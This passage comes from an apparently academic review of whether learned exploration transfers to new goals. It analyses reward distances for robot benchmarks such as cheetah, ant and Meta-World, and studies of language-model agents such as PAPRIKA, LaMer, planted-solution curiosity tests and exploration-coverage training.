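In one of the most common tests, a simulated two-legged robot called the cheetah has to run at an unknown target speed t. Its reward at each step is −|v − t|, where v is its current speed. The reward depends only on the state the robot enters, so the EPIC correlation between the rewards for two target speeds is their ordinary correlation.

If all speeds from 0 to 3 are equally likely, the rewards for target speeds 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.27, which gives a distance of 0.80. The rewards for targets 0 and 3 are −v and v − 3, so they are perfectly negatively correlated and their distance is 1. A researcher who trained the cheetah to stand still and tested it at speed 3 could therefore truthfully report the largest possible distance, even though all four targets belong to the same family.

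These figures depend heavily on coverage. If all speeds from 0 to 10 are equally likely, the correlation between targets 1 and 2 rises to 0.98 and the distance falls to 0.11, because most speeds are then too fast for both.

The test also requires very little exploration. A stationary cheetah gets a reward of exactly −t, so the first reward reveals the target speed, whether or not that speed was used in training.

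Kim and colleagues trained agents on target speeds from 0 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5, and tested them on five speeds in between. If speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 3.5, the reward for the test target of 0.75 is 0.09 from the nearest training reward, but the reward for 1.75 is 0.67 away, with a correlation of 0.11. The reward for 1.75 also lies outside the span of the training rewards, because any weighted sum of them is a straight line between 0.5 and 3, where the test reward peaks. The part that no weighted sum can reproduce is 0.60 of the test reward's size.

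This makes a target speed of 1.75 fairly unrelated to the training goals by two measures, although it lies midway between the training ranges. Kim and colleagues' method, which adds invented tasks to the training, came close to the return of an agent trained on all the speeds, while the other methods did clearly worse. Since the first reward reveals the target, the agents trained with those other methods probably lacked the ability to interpret an unfamiliar reward or to run at a new speed.

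Other tests vary the target direction. If the only choices are forward and backward, the two rewards are exact opposites. A four-legged robot called the ant can run in any direction on a plane, and its reward is its velocity in the target direction. If its velocity is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between the rewards for two target directions is the cosine of the angle between them.

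In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, the training directions were 0° and 90° and the test directions were 45°, 135° and 315°. Each test direction is 45° from the nearest training direction, so all three have a distance of 0.38. However, only the 45° reward lies in the hull, because it is a positive multiple of the sum of the two training rewards. The other two require subtracting one training reward from the other, so they lie only in the span. Most methods did poorly on this test.

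Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-World* that tests like these are too narrow. They say that an agent that has practised only running in different directions has little hope of quickly learning something entirely new, such as opening a door.

### Positions on a plane and on a table

The ant also appears in tests with hidden goal positions. Kim and colleagues trained it on goals less than 1 from the centre or between 2.5 and 3 from it, in every direction. They then tested it on four goals 1.75 from the centre. Each test goal is 0.75 from the nearest training goal, and they class the test as interpolation.

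The rewards give a different classification. The reward is minus the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. If R(x, y) is the reward for a goal at (x, y), then

R(1.75, 0) = R(1.75, 2) − R(1.6, 2) + R(1.6, 2.5) − R(0.5, 2.5) + R(0.5, 0).

All five goals on the right belong to the training family. The horizontal distances cancel except for the one to 1.75, and the vertical distances cancel except for the one to 0. The test reward is therefore in the span of the training rewards, but outside their hull because the sum needs negative weights. If the reward used straight-line distance, the test reward would be outside the span too.

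Manipulation tests also use hidden target positions. Yu and colleagues built Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles objects on a table. In its easiest test, ML1, the arm practises one skill, such as pushing an object to a hidden target, with 50 target positions and is then tested on 50 others from the same region. Testing on new draws like this is still common. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 40 variations of each skill and tested it on 10 from the same distribution. In the main experiments, the agent identifies each test task from recordings supplied in advance, so its success is not evidence of how it would explore.

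Kim and colleagues made ML1 harder by dividing the box of possible targets into 5 × 5 × 5 blocks and separating the 27 inner blocks from the 98 outer ones. The table gives success rates for two standard methods.

| Training targets | Test targets | RL², reaching | MAML, reaching | RL², pushing | MAML, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | Whole box | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Outer blocks | Inner blocks | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
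| Inner blocks | Outer blocks | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Success fell when the targets came from a withheld region, but the withheld regions were very close to the training regions. For reaching, the whole box measures 20 × 10 × 25 cm, so every outer test target is within 3.4 cm of the inner blocks. Yu and colleagues give 5 cm as an example of a success threshold. With that threshold, an arm that went to the nearest point of its training region would succeed every time.

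For pushing, the box is only 1 cm high, so every inner test target has part of the training region directly above or below it, at most 3 mm away. The lower scores show that learned behaviour can fail even on goals that hardly differ from the training goals. Because the test goals are so close to the training goals, success on them is weak evidence about unrelated goals.

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) describes a system that learns a loss function, the quantity that a new agent reduces as it learns. An evolutionary search adjusts the loss so that agents trained with it earn high returns across a family of tasks. In one test, the learned loss still worked when the targets, which had been east of the start during training, were moved to the west.

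Suppose the reward is minus the distance to the target and all positions from −2 to 2 on a line are equally likely. The rewards for targets at 1 and −1 then have a correlation of −0.73, which gives a reward distance of 0.93. But reflecting the line turns one task into the other, just as renumbering the rooms does in the ring. The system also transfers a loss function, not a policy, so each new agent learns from scratch and has no habit of moving in one direction to unlearn.

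### Opening a drawer after learning to close one

Meta-World's harder tests, ML10 and ML45, train the arm on 10 or 45 kinds of task and test it on 5 others. The agent can see the positions of objects, but not which task it has or where the target is. The test tasks are new, but they are related to the training tasks by design. Yu and colleagues write that they "intentionally select training tasks with structural similarity to the test tasks".

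The benchmark's code shows the similarity. ML10 trains the arm to close a drawer and open a door, and tests it on opening a drawer and closing a door. It also trains on sweeping an object and tests on sweeping one into a hole. The other two test tasks are putting an object on a shelf and pulling a lever. ML45 trains on opening and closing drawers and doors. It holds out locking and unlocking a door, closing a box, picking an object from a bin and inserting the gripper into a hole.

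The rewards for opening and closing a drawer share a part, even though the tasks look like opposites. All of Meta-World's rewards combine some or all of the terms for reaching, grasping and placing. Suppose that closing the drawer has reward A + B, where A rises as the gripper nears the handle and B rises as the drawer closes. Opening it then has reward A − B. If A and B are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the two rewards is zero and the distance is 0.71. That distance normally indicates unrelated goals, but these two rewards share one term and have opposite signs on the other. If A instead accounts for three quarters of the variance, the correlation is 0.5.

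Tasks with different names can also overlap. Yu and colleagues point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block can be nearly the same task, depending on where the objects and targets are.

The table gives the average of the highest success rates each method reached in the tests. PEARL, a third method, infers an embedding of the task.

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, test tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, test tasks |
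|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

RL² lost more than half its success on new tasks, while MAML did almost as well on ML45's test tasks as on its training tasks. These scores do not separate exploration from skill, because an arm that has learned to push things may close a door at its first attempt without exploring. The reward also rises as the gripper approaches the right object, which reduces the need to search.

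Such results are difficult to compare across papers because Meta-World's rewards changed. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), the first set of rewards was adapted from the reward for picking up and placing an object, and could reach about 1,200 per step. A later version replaced them with rewards between 0 and 10, and researchers kept comparing results from the two sets as if the rewards were the same.

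McLean and colleagues reran several methods on the same tasks with both sets of rewards, and some results differed greatly. On ten tasks, the multi-task method PaCo succeeded 26.2 per cent of the time with the old rewards and 73.6 per cent with the new ones. In the meta-RL tests, MAML did about equally well with either set, but RL² did much worse with the old one. McLean and colleagues think this is because RL² receives the raw rewards as input.

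Meta-World+ keeps both sets of rewards and lets the user choose between them. It adds a test of intermediate size, ML25, and lets researchers choose their own training and test tasks. MAML's success on new tasks was about the same whatever the size of the training set. McLean and colleagues conclude that future benchmarks should fill the gap between ML1, where only positions change, and ML10 and ML45, which have few kinds of task that differ greatly. Researchers can also use custom sets to run a more informative experiment, holding out tasks at several chosen distances to see where exploration stops transferring.

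### Curiosity programs in unfamiliar environments

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, changed the environment as well as the goal. They searched a set of about 52,000 programs, each with at most seven operations, for ones that give an agent a useful curiosity bonus. They ran half of the programs in a grid world and scored each by the number of different cells the agent visited.

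The best program has only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows, and gives a large bonus when the prediction changes a lot from one state to the next. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were variants of this one.

A second search looked for a formula to combine the bonus i with the task reward r, using a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. For small bonuses, the winning formula is roughly

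(1 − t/T) i + (t/T) r,

where t is the current step and T is the agent's whole lifetime. The agent thus starts out curious and gradually shifts to the task.

More than 90 per cent of the programs that did significantly well in the grid world also did well at landing the spacecraft and swinging up a jointed arm. The 16 best programs were then tested on two walking robots. The table gives the range within one standard deviation of the mean reward per episode.

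| Bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Designed by researchers | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

EPIC and STARC cannot measure how far these test rewards are from the training reward, because both compare rewards on the same transitions, and a jointed robot and a grid shown as an image have no transitions in common. But the goals are different in kind, which makes this one of the widest transfers of exploration in the literature.

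This experiment is weak evidence for the argument from transfer, however, because the training goal was to visit new places, so the search did not discover that exploring is useful for some other goal. Each robot also learned its policy from scratch over 500,000 steps, with the bonus in its reward. The experiment shows that a rule for rewarding curiosity can be useful in many environments, as hand-written rules can, but not that an agent trained on one goal keeps exploring under another.

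### MetaBFM: three modes in one agent

Grigsby and colleagues tested a single trained agent on a wider range of new objectives. Their system, MetaBFM, combines meta-RL with a *behaviour foundation model*, a network that learns to pursue many possible rewards without receiving any during training. The network learns features φ of each state and, for every list of weights z, a policy that maximises φ · z. In a new task, MetaBFM uses linear regression to find the weights that best fit the rewards it receives, then follows the matching policy. This is a form of successor features in which the network learns the features itself.

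MetaBFM adds a memory, a network that infers the environment's dynamics from recent experience, and a second estimate of value. During training, the policy maximises

(1 − α) Q_SF + α Q_R.

Q_SF is the value of an action for the reward φ · z. Q_R is its value for a mixture of a curiosity bonus and the task reward, (1 − β) r_bonus + β r_task. The bonus is high for states that are new within the current trial and for steps that the dynamics network predicted badly. The system trains with many values of α and β, and the experimenters choose which values to use in each test.

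| Mode | α | β | What the policy maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-following | 1 | 1 | Task reward, as in ordinary meta-RL |
| Exploration | 1 | 0 | Curiosity bonus |
| Inference | 0 | 0 | The reward inferred from experience so far |

The agent does not decide when to explore, and Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the settings for a new task is an unsolved problem. Even the inference mode has built-in exploration through Thompson sampling, which draws new weights at every step from those plausible given the rewards so far.

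In ColorGrid, each cell of a grid has a hidden random reward, and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. A hidden rearrangement of the cells' labels also scrambles what the agent observes. Ordinary meta-RL agents did well on new rewards only after training on many reward functions; with few, they overfitted. A plain behaviour foundation model adapted to new rewards without training on any reward functions, but failed when the arrangement of the cells also varied. MetaBFM could use its inference mode when there were few training rewards, and its reward-following mode matched ordinary meta-RL when there were many.

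ColorGrid shows most clearly that adding training tasks changes whether a test goal is unrelated. A 9 × 9 grid has 81 rewards, and subtracting their average leaves 80 free dimensions. The table gives typical values for a new random reward.

| Training rewards | Correlation with the nearest | EPIC distance to the nearest | Distance from the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
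| 40 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0 |

With 80 training rewards, every test reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, but it correlates only weakly with the nearest one. Even with 10,000 training rewards, none is a close match.

For every reward in this family, including the test rewards, the best way to explore is to visit cells until a good one turns up. An episode of 80 steps is, in principle, just long enough to visit every cell. But an agent trained on only two reward functions can tell them apart by checking a single cell, so it doesn't need to learn a full search. This probably explains part of the overfitting.

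In a 5 × 5 version with sparse rewards, Grigsby and colleagues had the agent explore first and then switch to inference. This agent did better than one that used inference throughout, so the curiosity bonus helped it find rewards that it had missed with Thompson sampling alone.

In the wind test with the withheld upper-left quadrant, the agent starts at the centre of the plane and the hidden goals lie on a circle of radius 1. The convex hull of the training goals is the disc minus the piece cut off by the straight line from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). It covers 64 per cent of the withheld quadrant's area, but the test goals are all on the circle, so none lies in the hull. The farthest, at 135°, is 0.29 outside the hull and 0.77 from the nearest training goal.

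The test rewards also lie outside the span of the training rewards. The reward at a position s is e^(−‖s − g‖), plus 1 inside a small disc around the goal g, and no weighted sum of the training rewards has a sharp peak at a new goal.

The same search still works in all four quadrants. At the centre, the reward is about 0.37 for every goal, so the agent cannot tell from this reward which direction the goal is in. The agent can find which way the reward increases by taking a few short steps, and it can detect the wind from its own drift.

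An agent that had learned this search would find the withheld goals about as easily as the others. The ordinary meta-RL agent did not, which suggests that it had learned to choose among familiar directions. MetaBFM did much better in its inference mode, but it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, longer than its three-episode training trials. On new goals in the three familiar quadrants, its reward-following mode nearly matched ordinary meta-RL.

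**Walker.** The simulated walking body trained only with the reward for walking, which gives full marks for being upright, with the torso above 1.2 m, and moving forward at 1 m/s or more. The test rewards were:

- standing, which drops the speed requirement;
- running, which raises the required speed to 8 m/s;
- walking backward, which gives nothing for moving forward at 1 m/s, half marks for standing still and full marks for moving backward at 1 m/s;
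- crouching, which requires a torso height between 0.6 and 0.9 m; and
- crouch-walking, which adds the speed requirement to crouching.

Standing is hardly a new goal, because any agent that walks well also meets its requirements. Ordinary meta-RL handled standing and running but failed to follow the other three rewards. In inference mode, MetaBFM kept improving on these three well beyond the two episodes in each of its training trials.

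No torso height meets the requirements for both walking and crouching. If all heights from 0 to 1.5 m are equally likely and only the height requirement counts, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.25, which gives a distance of 0.79. Moving forward faster raises the reward for walking and lowers the reward for walking backward.

The failure of ordinary meta-RL does not show that learned exploration breaks down at these distances, because the agent may never have learned to search for goals. It trained on only one reward function, so it had to learn about its body but gained nothing by testing which behaviour the reward favoured. A better test would train on several rewards, such as walking, standing and running, and then hold out crouching.

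The last test used ML45, a Meta-World benchmark with 45 training tasks and 5 held-out ones. To save computation, Grigsby and colleagues started with recordings from a long meta-RL run. They trained MetaBFM only once, so the results may partly reflect chance. On the training tasks, MetaBFM's reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-RL.

Of the two modes that maximise Q_R, exploration mode kept moving the gripper to new parts of the table from one episode to the next, while reward-following mode largely repeated its first attempt. The same network produced both patterns, so the difference comes from what it was maximising, and here the explicit bonus rather than the task reward kept the agent exploring.

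This is limited evidence against the idea that training on many tasks is enough to produce a general explorer. Repeating the first attempt makes sense if it succeeded, and training trials lasted only two episodes, which left little time to benefit from searching. The reward for approaching the right object also guides the agent within the first episode.

On the five held-out tasks, the inference mode almost never succeeded, however random the Thompson sampling was, and the reward-following mode also failed. Grigsby and colleagues therefore tried an easier objective in all 50 environments, moving the gripper to a hidden point. They chose points near places the exploration mode had visited, so that the necessary movements were within the agent's experience. The inference mode kept improving over many episodes, while the other two modes succeeded at close to chance rates.

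The reward came from Meta-World's reaching task, one of the 45 training tasks, but its combination with objects such as a drawer was new. During training, the objects on the table always indicated the kind of task, and an agent can learn to rely on them and ignore a reward that contradicts them. The exploration mode failed for a different reason, because it covered the table but did not use the reward to return to the right place. Covering new ground and identifying the goal are separate abilities, and in MetaBFM they come from different parts of the system.

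### The test sets compared

None of the test goals in the table appeared in training. An asterisk marks an entry from the calculations above, not from the studies. "Same search" means that one way of exploring suits both the training goals and the test goal, whether or not the trained agent learned it.

| Test goal | EPIC distance to nearest training reward | In the span? | Same search? | Result |
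|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah at speed 1.75, between the training ranges | 0.67* | No* | Yes* | Training on invented tasks came close to training on every speed |
| Ant running at 135°, trained on 0° and 90° | 0.38* | Yes* | Yes* | Most methods struggled |
| Target to the west, trained on targets to the east | 0.93* | No* | No* | The learned loss function still worked |
| Opening a drawer, trained on closing one (ML10) | 0.71 if half the reward is shared* | Not calculated | Not measured | 13 to 36 per cent success over the five test tasks |
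| Walking robots, with a curiosity program from a grid world | Undefined* | Undefined* | The same bonus worked | As good as bonuses designed by researchers |
| New ColorGrid reward, 10,000 training rewards | 0.54* | Yes* | Yes* | Meta-RL did well only with many training rewards |
| Wind, goals in the withheld quadrant | Not calculated | No* | Yes* | Inference mode clearly beat ordinary meta-RL |
| Crouching, trained on walking | 0.79, from height alone* | No* | No search for goals in training* | Ordinary meta-RL failed; inference mode improved |
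| Five held-out tasks in ML45, MetaBFM | Not calculated | Not calculated | Not measured | Reward-following and inference modes both failed |

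## Held-out tasks in studies of language-model agents

Researchers have also tested whether exploration transfers in language models, which are networks trained to continue text. A language-model agent reads a description of its task, writes an action as text and then reads the result. The same agent can play a word game and a grid game, so researchers can hold out whole games as well as individual goals. These tests look more demanding than moving a target to a new place on a table, but researchers cannot use EPIC or STARC to check whether they are.

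### Why the reward metrics do not carry over

Like the grid world and the walking robots, two text games usually share no transitions on which to compare their rewards. For example, a transition in twenty questions is a yes-or-no question and its answer, while in Minesweeper it is the uncovering of a cell.

One way around this is to treat all text as a single environment. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes every task as a black box that takes in a string and returns a string, which gives all tasks the same possible actions. But the resulting distances are not very informative. The paper's version of Wordle, a game of guessing a secret five-letter word, has 2,315 possible secret words. If each is equally likely to be guessed and only the secret word earns a reward, the rewards for any two different secret words have a correlation of −1/2,314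 and an EPIC distance of 0.71. The distance between Wordle and Mastermind is also about 0.71, because a winning game of one is never a winning game of the other.

A held-out word in Wordle can count as an unrelated goal or as no new goal, depending on how researchers describe the game. If the secret word is part of the hidden state, every task has the same reward function, which is 1 when the guess matches the secret. The tasks then differ only in their starting state, so the distance between any two is 0.

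A further problem is that many agent tasks report only success or failure at the end, as Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Cooling a mug and heating a mug both involve finding it and carrying it to an appliance, but EPIC cannot detect these shared steps if only the finished job earns a reward. STARC could detect them, provided both tasks take place in the same simulated kitchen.

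Unlike an RL² agent, a language-model agent usually reads its goal in the instructions. It still has to discover a hidden fact, such as the secret word or the location of the mug.

### Names, groups and domains in place of distances

Researchers have no usable metric, so they sort tasks by judgement. Liu, Guan and colleagues distinguish *in-domain* tests, such as shopping on eBay after training on Amazon, from *cross-domain* tests, such as solving maths problems after training on shopping. They point out that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from in-domain tests.

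They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, to find properties of a training environment that predict success elsewhere. *State information richness* is how much the agent has to read at each step, and *planning complexity* is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions. Robustness is how well the agent did in the other environments.

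| Training environment | Information richness | Planning complexity | Cross-domain robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban (pushing a box on a grid) | High | High | High |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | Medium | High | High |

SciWorld and ALFWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet training on Sokoban led to better results in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did. Similar text was therefore a poor guide to transfer. Four environments are too few to establish what matters instead, but Liu, Guan and colleagues tested one of their two properties directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent read, and its cross-domain results improved.

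Both properties describe a single environment, so neither is a distance between two tasks. The study also measures success rather than exploration. In the preliminary experiments, success in unseen environments fell as training went on, so better transfer here may only mean a smaller drop.

### PAPRIKA and the games left out of training

Tajwar and colleagues built PAPRIKA, a method for teaching a language model to gather information. They wrote ten groups of text tasks that an agent can hardly solve without exploring. Each group is one kind of game, and its tasks differ in the secret word, city or fault. Most groups have 500 to about 1,500 training tasks, with separate tasks for testing.

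The training has three steps:

1. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts each training task 20 times (100 times in Mastermind), with settings that make its attempts varied.
2. The model trains on 17,181 successful attempts.
3. It then trains on 5,260 pairs of attempts at the same task, learning to prefer the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns to one that failed or took much longer.

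PAPRIKA uses no novelty bonus, so it supports premise 3, that the exploration came from training, better than MetaBFM does. But the model learns only from its own attempts, so training partly selects strategies it could already use. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a good starting model.

Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on all ten groups, and its average success rate on new tasks from those groups rose by 47 per cent. In a more demanding test, they left one group out of training and tested the model on that group. They show results for six left-out groups, and success rose in all of them, though only slightly in Mastermind.

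Leaving out one group often leaves a similar one in the training set:

| Left-out group | Closest remaining group | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | Guess my city | Questions that narrow down a hidden answer |
| Wordle | Mastermind | Guesses marked for correct and misplaced symbols |
| Battleship | Minesweeper | Uncovering the cells of a grid |
| Customer service | Murder mystery | Enquiries that reveal a hidden cause |
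| Cellular automata | Mastermind, loosely | Revising a guess after feedback |
| Choosing the best bandit arm | None | Not applicable |

The same applies if the groups in each of the first four rows are swapped. To test transfer to a new kind of game, researchers would have to leave out both members of a pair.

This resemblance does not predict the results very well. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, but performance on it hardly improved. In the bandit task, the agent has 20 presses to work out which of several buttons gives a reward most often. No other task closely resembles it, yet its success rate rose from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent.

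Training improved the model's score on the bandit task, which looks like the study's strongest evidence of transfer, but the score does not show that the model had learned to direct its exploration. A simple baseline that ignores all results until the end does better. In the five-button version that Tajwar and colleagues describe, the best button pays out 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others at most 30 to 40 per cent. The baseline presses every button four times and names the one that paid most often, breaking ties at random. It finds the best button about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

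Formatting could also explain part of the gain. In the bandit task and five other groups, the agent has to mark its answers in a prescribed way, and a single mistake ends the attempt as a failure. If the starting model had a 2 per cent chance of making such a mistake in each of its 21 replies, it would fail about 35 per cent of attempts for this reason alone. Practice in the other groups might halve the error rate, which would raise success from 42 to about 52 per cent without any better exploration. Scoring only the correctly formatted attempts would show how much of the gain remains.

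In another test, a standard bandit task scored by the reward lost along the way, PAPRIKA beat the starting model only when there were few buttons. It also beat the starting model at Wordle with words of four letters or of six to ten letters, but these games differ little from the five-letter version it was trained on.

### Meta-RL with several attempts

PAPRIKA trains on single episodes. LaMer, the system in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses the multi-episode training that produces explorers in the corridor. The agent gets three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before the next one. Success in a later attempt also counts towards the return of earlier attempts, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt.

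The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the study.

| Task | Method | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Ordinary RL | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% |

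In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse at first and better later, as expected of an agent that gives up early success to gain information. But an agent could produce the same pattern by varying its attempts, without learning from them. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard, an agent that won 44.1 per cent of the time and learned nothing between attempts would win 82.5 per cent of boards within three attempts. The figure would be lower on real boards because they differ in difficulty, so the table alone cannot show how much LaMer learned from its failures. Repeating the test with the agent's memory erased between attempts would show this.

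In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole board, so its improvement is more likely to come from correcting a bad plan than from exploring.

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others:

| Method | Cool an object and place it | Pick up two objects and place them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary RL | 58.1% | 36.0% |
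| LaMer | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Both test tasks are close to the training tasks. The first differs from heating an object and placing it, which the agents had already practised, mostly in the appliance it requires. The second is another training task done twice. As in training, the agent has to search a house for the object it needs. Jiang and colleagues describe the transfer modestly, as reaching harder versions of the same environments and "relatively similar domains".

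### Discovering information and using it

An agent can also come across useful information and fail to use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing a task's complete solution where the agent was likely to see it. They added a file called solution.sh to the agent's folder in Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software). In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, the help page listed a command that returned the solution.

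They counted how often an agent saw the solution and how often it then opened, ran or requested it. Across three models, the ranges were:

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability *environmental curiosity*, the tendency to investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They checked several other explanations. Renaming the file made little difference. Instructing one model to run the file raised its success on Terminal-Bench from 56 to 82 per cent, so it was able to use the solution. A second language model read the reasoning of agents that had ignored the solution and found none that suspected a trap.

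This last check covers only what the agents wrote down. An agent whose training discouraged cheating might ignore an answer key without mentioning it. This would not imply a lack of curiosity, and it may not be a failing. A useful planted clue that is obviously not an answer key would avoid the ambiguity.

Engländer and colleagues also conclude that curiosity does not transfer across domains. They trained copies of one model on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, on software repairs or on AppWorld tasks, using only the shortest successful attempt at each task. They base the conclusion on the first two copies, each of which interacted with the solution more often in its own domain. Dividing the interaction rate by the discovery rate shows how often an agent used a solution it had seen:

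| Test | Training | Saw it | Interacted with it | Interacted, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Similar tasks | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repairs | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 65.6% | 40.8% | 62% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Similar tasks (software repairs) | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal-Bench-like tasks | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
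| AppWorld | Similar tasks | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |
| AppWorld | Terminal-Bench-like tasks | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

On Terminal-Bench, all three copies used a solution about equally often once they had seen it. The copies trained elsewhere interacted with it less because they discovered it less often, and the study's definition of curiosity covers only what happens after discovery. In AppWorld, the copy trained elsewhere was more curious. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of its training, since they count 4 of Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks as similar to AppWorld's. Only the SWE-Bench Verified result fits the claim, and that comparison used one training run for each copy.

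The comparison also lacks a baseline. To show that curiosity failed to transfer, researchers would need to know how often the model used planted solutions before this training. Engländer and colleagues attribute the trained copies' curiosity to the task-specific training. If they are right, most of the curiosity of the copy trained on software repairs transferred to Terminal-Bench, where it interacted with the solution nearly as often as the copy trained on tasks similar to Terminal-Bench's. A fairer reading is that curiosity was low everywhere and transferred unevenly.

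### Rewarding exploration directly

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration without a task. They told agents to learn as much as possible about an environment within 100 steps, then measured the share of its locations, objects and possible actions that the agents had discovered. They call this share *exploration checkpoint coverage*. The environments were ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextCraft, a game of gathering materials and combining them.

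Training on tasks alone reduced coverage. Average coverage fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent for the small model Qwen3-4B, and from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model of late 2025, covered 89.5 per cent, so poor coverage is not a limitation of all language models.

An agent may have low coverage in this test because it is unable to explore, or because it explores only as a means to a goal. In one example, an agent trained only on tasks looked around a bedroom once and declared itself finished, which fits both explanations. The agent was instructed to explore, so it may instead have lost the ability to follow instructions unlike those in its training.

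Ye and colleagues therefore also examined failed attempts at ordinary tasks. Agents trained only on tasks repeated actions at a rate of 63 per cent and sought information at a rate of 1 per cent, compared with 25 and 7.5 per cent for agents whose training also rewarded exploration. This is better evidence that training on tasks alone had narrowed the agents' behaviour.

Ye and colleagues trained exploration directly by using coverage as a reward. The best mixture had five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success over the three environments, with and without a chance to explore before receiving the task.

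| Training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The opportunity to explore helped only the agents that had been trained to explore. The others gathered too little useful information to improve their results.

The third row shows transfer in the opposite direction from the other studies. The agent more than doubled its success at tasks, even though it had never been rewarded for completing one. Some of this improvement must come from practice with the environment's commands, which any kind of training would provide.

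These agents trained in the same environments they were tested in. Ye and colleagues also altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what had to be done before an action would work, or adding similar objects as distractors. Agents with both kinds of training performed best, especially when they could explore first. But the study never held out a whole environment from training, and the designers explicitly rewarded exploration, so it supports neither premise 2 nor premise 3.

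### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of exploration. Tajwar and colleagues want an agent to gather only the information it needs for its task, whereas coverage rewards it for discovering everything. An agent that plays twenty questions perfectly could therefore score badly on coverage. It could also ignore a planted file, because its training never included an unexpected source of help. So an agent could succeed at PAPRIKA's games and fail the other two tests.

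Training explains some of the remaining differences between results. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary task training narrows exploration. This may be compatible with LaMer's success because their task-only agents had one attempt at each task, while LaMer's had three. Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agent similarly needed repeated episodes to learn to explore. Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent's attempts were less varied after ordinary reinforcement learning than after LaMer.

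PAPRIKA and the copies trained by Engländer and colleagues both learned from short successful attempts. This training can teach exploration in one set of tasks and discourage it in another. In twenty questions, the shortest successful attempt is the one with the most informative questions, while in a software repair it may be the one in which the model never opens an unnecessary file.

There is little evidence that distance between tasks explains the disagreement. PAPRIKA improved on a bandit task that resembles none of its training games, while curiosity reportedly failed to transfer between two sets of tasks that both involve typing commands into a terminal. But without a common measure of distance, nobody can rule out that explanation. Giving one agent all the tests would be more direct. For example, Jiang's and Ye's teams both trained Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, so researchers could measure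 a LaMer agent's coverage and see whether it uses a planted clue.

### What the model has already read

In a gridworld study, the agent knows nothing before training, so a held-out task is new to it. A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. That text almost certainly includes the rules of popular games like Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship and Minesweeper, and advice on how to play them. When researchers hold Wordle out of PAPRIKA's training, they exclude it only from *fine-tuning*, the later and much smaller stage.

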